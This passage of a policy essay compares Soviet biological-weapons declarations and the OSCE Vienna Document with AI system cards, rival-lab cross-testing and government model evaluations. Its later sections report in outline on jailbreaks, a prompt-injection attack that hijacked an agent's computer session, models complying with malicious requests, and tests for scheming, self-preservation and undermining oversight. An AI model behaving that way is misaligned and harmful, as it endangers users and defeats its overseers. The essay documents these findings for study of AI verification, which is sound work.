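The Soviet Union took part in the exchange while running an illegal weapons program. Its leaders had approved a major expansion at the end of 1971, just before the convention opened for signature. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some of them in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization. Reserve factories could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to.

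In the autumn of 1987, the Soviet Union published what appears to have been its first declaration, a list of about 20 laboratories equipped to handle dangerous organisms. The Soviet government admitted that the military ran four of them, including one in Sverdlovsk, where an anthrax outbreak had killed civilians in 1979. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Move Toward Pact to Ban Chemical Arms* reported that American officials were suspicious because the list did not mention anthrax work at any of the four.

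Although the list hid the weapons program, it had some value because it gave American officials a written statement to question. In 1988 they asked Moscow for more information about Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet side answered and later corrected what it had said about the laboratory's location. The U.S. State Department's *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (1989) calls the reply a useful basis for further questions. The Soviet side also had questions about American laboratories working under military contracts. American officials offered to trade information step by step, starting with lists of published scientific papers.

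But these questions did not uncover the program. American officials already suspected Sverdlovsk, because the victims lived downwind of the laboratory and satellites had observed the cleanup. The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in October 1989. Employees of AI developers could provide similar evidence about their companies.

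Earlier denials made it harder for Soviet officials to tell the truth. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed sharing some information with the Americans. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict the country's claims never to have had biological weapons, and the ministry backed down. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes the memos from this dispute and what followed. In August 1990 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. British and American experts who visited some of the sites in January 1991 left more suspicious than before.

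In September 1992 a Russian deputy foreign minister admitted that the offensive program had run from 1946 until that March, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). The Soviet Union had deceived other members throughout the first five years of the exchange. Russia then agreed to let British and American visitors into its military laboratories, but talks on the details ended in 1996 without success. The State Department still assesses that Russia has an offensive program and calls its reports "incomplete and misleading". That is a rival's judgment, and no neutral inspector can confirm or refute it.

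### An error in the 2023 proposal

The 2023 workshop that proposed cards as confidence-building measures did not treat the biological convention as a warning. Shoker and colleagues group it with the treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons and write that all three "include mechanisms for third-party verification". This is wrong about the biological convention, which has no such mechanisms in the usual sense of the term.

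The closest thing to verification in the convention is Article VI, which lets a member ask the United Nations Security Council to investigate a suspected breach and requires members to cooperate with any investigation. Article V also commits them to consult one another about problems. But both articles apply only after someone has raised a concern, and the countries with a veto in the Council could block an investigation of themselves. Unlike the chemical weapons treaty, the biological convention has no international organization to carry it out, only a support unit that its members decided in 2022 to enlarge from three people to four.

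Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) began negotiating a binding verification agreement in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001. A new working group must report to a conference in 2027. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reported in August that Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and that the United States had questioned whether verification should be legally binding.

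The error matters because the convention is a much better precedent for cards than for verification. Its declarations are voluntary in practice and hard to check, and each party writes its own. A reader of the workshop's proceedings could wrongly conclude that inspectors check the declarations.

### How the Vienna Document works

The Vienna Document has the checks that the biological declarations lack. It covers the 57 countries of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including Russia, the United States and Ukraine. By December 15 each year, governments send one another data on their armed forces. They also exchange information on their defense plans and budgets, and calendars of large military activities.

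Other countries can visit military units to compare them with the data, and inspect an area to see what troops are doing there. If an exercise is above a certain size, the host has to announce it in advance and invite observers. A government worried about unusual troop movements can ask for an explanation and then call a meeting. These are political commitments, so a country that ignores them does not violate a treaty.

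Russia used this weakness before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It had declined to explain a troop buildup in 2021, though it let Swiss inspectors visit two border regions. In early 2022 it stopped hosting inspections and data checks, citing the COVID-19 pandemic. On January 26 it told other members that its joint exercise with Belarus was too small to require notice. A week later it dismissed talk of an invasion as "hysteria". The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations* (2026) states that Russia then missed every meeting other countries called under the document.

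Russia was visibly refusing to cooperate, but the pandemic gave it a plausible excuse. Armenia, Poland and Tajikistan still had inspections officially paused at the end of 2024, and none of them was preparing to invade a neighbor. A missing system card can be ambiguous in the same way.

The exchange of data lasted a little longer than the inspections. Russia last supplied its annual data in December 2021. European Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) reports that Russia said in a letter of January 16, 2023, that it would not send any for that year. The Czech Republic had already suspended its obligations toward Russia, and Ukraine had said it would not take part. Russia argued that anything it sent would reach both countries, and a Foreign Ministry official told TASS that Ukraine's military might use the data.

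Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defense minister, argued more broadly that without trust, verification becomes "a source of intelligence information" (quoted in Rosa Hernández, 2023, *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange*). The argument served Russia's interests, but information that reassures a neighbor in peacetime can indeed help it choose targets in a war. AI developers make a milder version of this argument when they redact details that could help attackers or competitors.

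By February 2023, 50 of the 57 members had supplied their data for the year. The system therefore continued to work among countries that mostly did not fear one another, but not for Russia, whose forces worried them most. By 2024 Russia was withholding its data even from governments that had sent it theirs, and nobody asked to inspect Russian territory.

The Vienna Document was meant to prevent wars that start by mistake. More data would not have corrected any mistake Russia made about Ukraine's intentions, and Russia did not want to correct other countries' beliefs about its own intentions. Inspections could at most have made Russia's preparations to invade harder to deny.

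Attempts to repair the system have made little progress. Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control* reported that in June 2026 the OSCE's secretary general proposed that members replace the exchange of historical data with a shared, current picture of military activity. In December, Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026) quoted a Russian envoy as rejecting any independent role for the organization in a future arms control system. The other European examples that Shoker and colleagues cited as models of data exchange and verification, the treaties on conventional forces and on observation flights, have both collapsed.

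| | Biological declarations | Vienna Document | System cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes them | Governments | Governments | Companies |
| What they describe | Laboratories, outbreaks, past programs | Forces, budgets, planned exercises | A model's abilities, faults and safeguards |
| Can a rival check? | Not routinely | Yes, if the host allows inspections | Only if it can test the model |
| Do they cover military use? | Yes, biodefense and past weapons programs | Yes | Rarely |
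| Main failure so far | The Soviet Union hid its program | Russia stopped hosting inspections, then stopped sending data | Late, missing or selective cards |

### What a card cannot tell a rival about intentions

Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, argues that AI is especially difficult for rivals to interpret because the same model can serve a hospital or an army. Hickey worked at OpenAI and had signed the workshop proceedings a year earlier. He builds on a theory by Vaynman and Volpe, who ask how easily outsiders can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones, and how deeply the technology is embedded in both sectors.

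If outsiders cannot easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, they need more information to be reassured. If the technology is also embedded throughout the armed forces, an inspector gathering that information will see military weaknesses too, which gives the host a good reason to keep inspectors out. A technology with both properties is the hardest to monitor, and Hickey thinks general-purpose AI models usually have both.

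He follows the difficulty through four stages of a model's development:

- **Inputs.** A data center that trains climate models can also run military simulations. Hickey still considers computing power the most promising input to monitor.
- **Abilities.** A model that helps diagnose patients could be adapted to sort casualties on a battlefield.
- **Products.** An army could turn software that plans commercial deliveries into software that plans military supplies.
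- **Deployment.** Much depends on who may use the model and on how much work it takes to fit it into military systems.

Cards are most informative about models' abilities, where civilian and military uses are hard to separate, and much less informative about how armed forces deploy the models. The State Department similarly has difficulty separating Iran's permitted public health research from work that the Biological Weapons Convention would prohibit, and Iran's incomplete reports make this harder.

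Hickey suggests that states agree on red lines for military competition, share more information and limit particular weapons. His historical example is the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Limits on weapons are easier to check than limits on models, because an inspector can count missile launchers but cannot see how someone is using a copied model file.

### Two companies test each other's models

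AI companies come closer to inspections when they let a competitor test their models. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other access to models with some of the surrounding safeguards switched off. Both published their findings that August.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight. It found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much too willing to help simulated users with harmful projects, including synthesizing drugs and planning terrorist attacks. The finding was especially useful for GPT-4.1, because OpenAI had declined to publish a card for it and customers learned about the safety problem from a competitor.

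OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on following instructions in the right order of priority, resisting jailbreaks, avoiding false statements and scheming. The Claude models did well on conflicting instructions but were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false statements, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models answered more of these questions but also got more wrong. A buyer's preference could therefore depend on whether they saw the number of false answers or the number of correct ones.

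Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models. This was its most favorable result and is also its most believable, since competitors have a reason to make each other look bad. The harsher results deserve more caution. Each company had developed its tests while working on its own models, so a competitor's model could do badly partly because the setting was unfamiliar.

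The exchange also depended on goodwill. That same summer, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. Either company could have ended the testing as easily as Russia ended its inspections.

### What government testers found

Government institutes have tested models more deeply than rival developers have. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

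CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that misled the model could take control of the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's July card for the product had a section on attacks of this general kind, but the company did not know about these flaws. It fixed them within one business day of CAISI's report.

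The British institute worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it prototypes, model versions without the usual refusals, and access to the reasoning of the program that monitors for misuse. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. At Anthropic, government testers found a jailbreak that worked on many different harmful requests and escaped detection, and the company redesigned part of its safeguards in response.

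In each case the testers found a flaw that the company did not know about and so could not have put in its card, and the company then changed its product. This is better evidence of an effect than any card provides, but the companies were cooperating with their own government or a close ally, and had little reason to fear that the testers would use the flaws against them. If an American company gave a Chinese institute the same access, it would be showing a rival state how to defeat its safeguards.

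### Chinese documents and American tests

DeepSeek's first paper on its R1 model, in January 2025, mostly described how the company had trained it and included almost nothing on safety tests. During peer review, DeepSeek added details about its data and an account of the model's safety, and the journal *Nature* published the revised version that September.

DeepSeek rated the safety of R1 itself as moderate, about the same as the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated it higher when used with DeepSeek's separate risk-control system. It also acknowledged that jailbreaks could get dangerous content from R1 and that further training could weaken its safeguards. These admissions matter because R1 is an open-weight model. People who download it do not automatically get the risk-control system, so the moderate rating is the one that applies to them.

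The journal's reviewers did part of what an outside reviewer of a system card would do, but eight months after the release. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's low scores for risk disclosure in the Stanford index suggest that such detail was unusual for Chinese developers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, is another exception. In July 2025 it published a framework for severe AI risks and a report that applied the framework to recent models. The laboratory used yellow lines for early warning and red lines for unacceptable danger, and concluded that none of the models had crossed a red line.

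Two weeks after the *Nature* paper, CAISI published its own evaluation of three DeepSeek models, which it had downloaded and run on its own servers. With a common jailbreak, R1's May 2025 version complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Software agents built on that version were also, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow an attacker's instructions.

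CAISI's findings are compatible with DeepSeek's, because DeepSeek compared R1 with a model more than a year old, while CAISI used newer ones. But the two documents leave very different impressions. CAISI also had a political purpose. The Trump administration had asked for a study of Chinese models, and the commerce secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. A Chinese official would have reason to suspect the choice of tests, but could check that suspicion by repeating them, because the models are public.

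Open-weight release therefore lets a rival check without asking permission, which neither the biological declarations nor a card does. A tester can measure what the downloaded model does, but cannot see the training data, any stronger model that the company has not released, or what the Chinese armed forces do with either model.

American officials can check Chinese models much more easily than Chinese officials can check American ones. The leading American models are closed, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services in China. A Chinese tester who gets access through another country has to work around the model's public safeguards to learn what it can do. For anything else, including results on unreleased versions, the tester depends on what the American company chose to publish.
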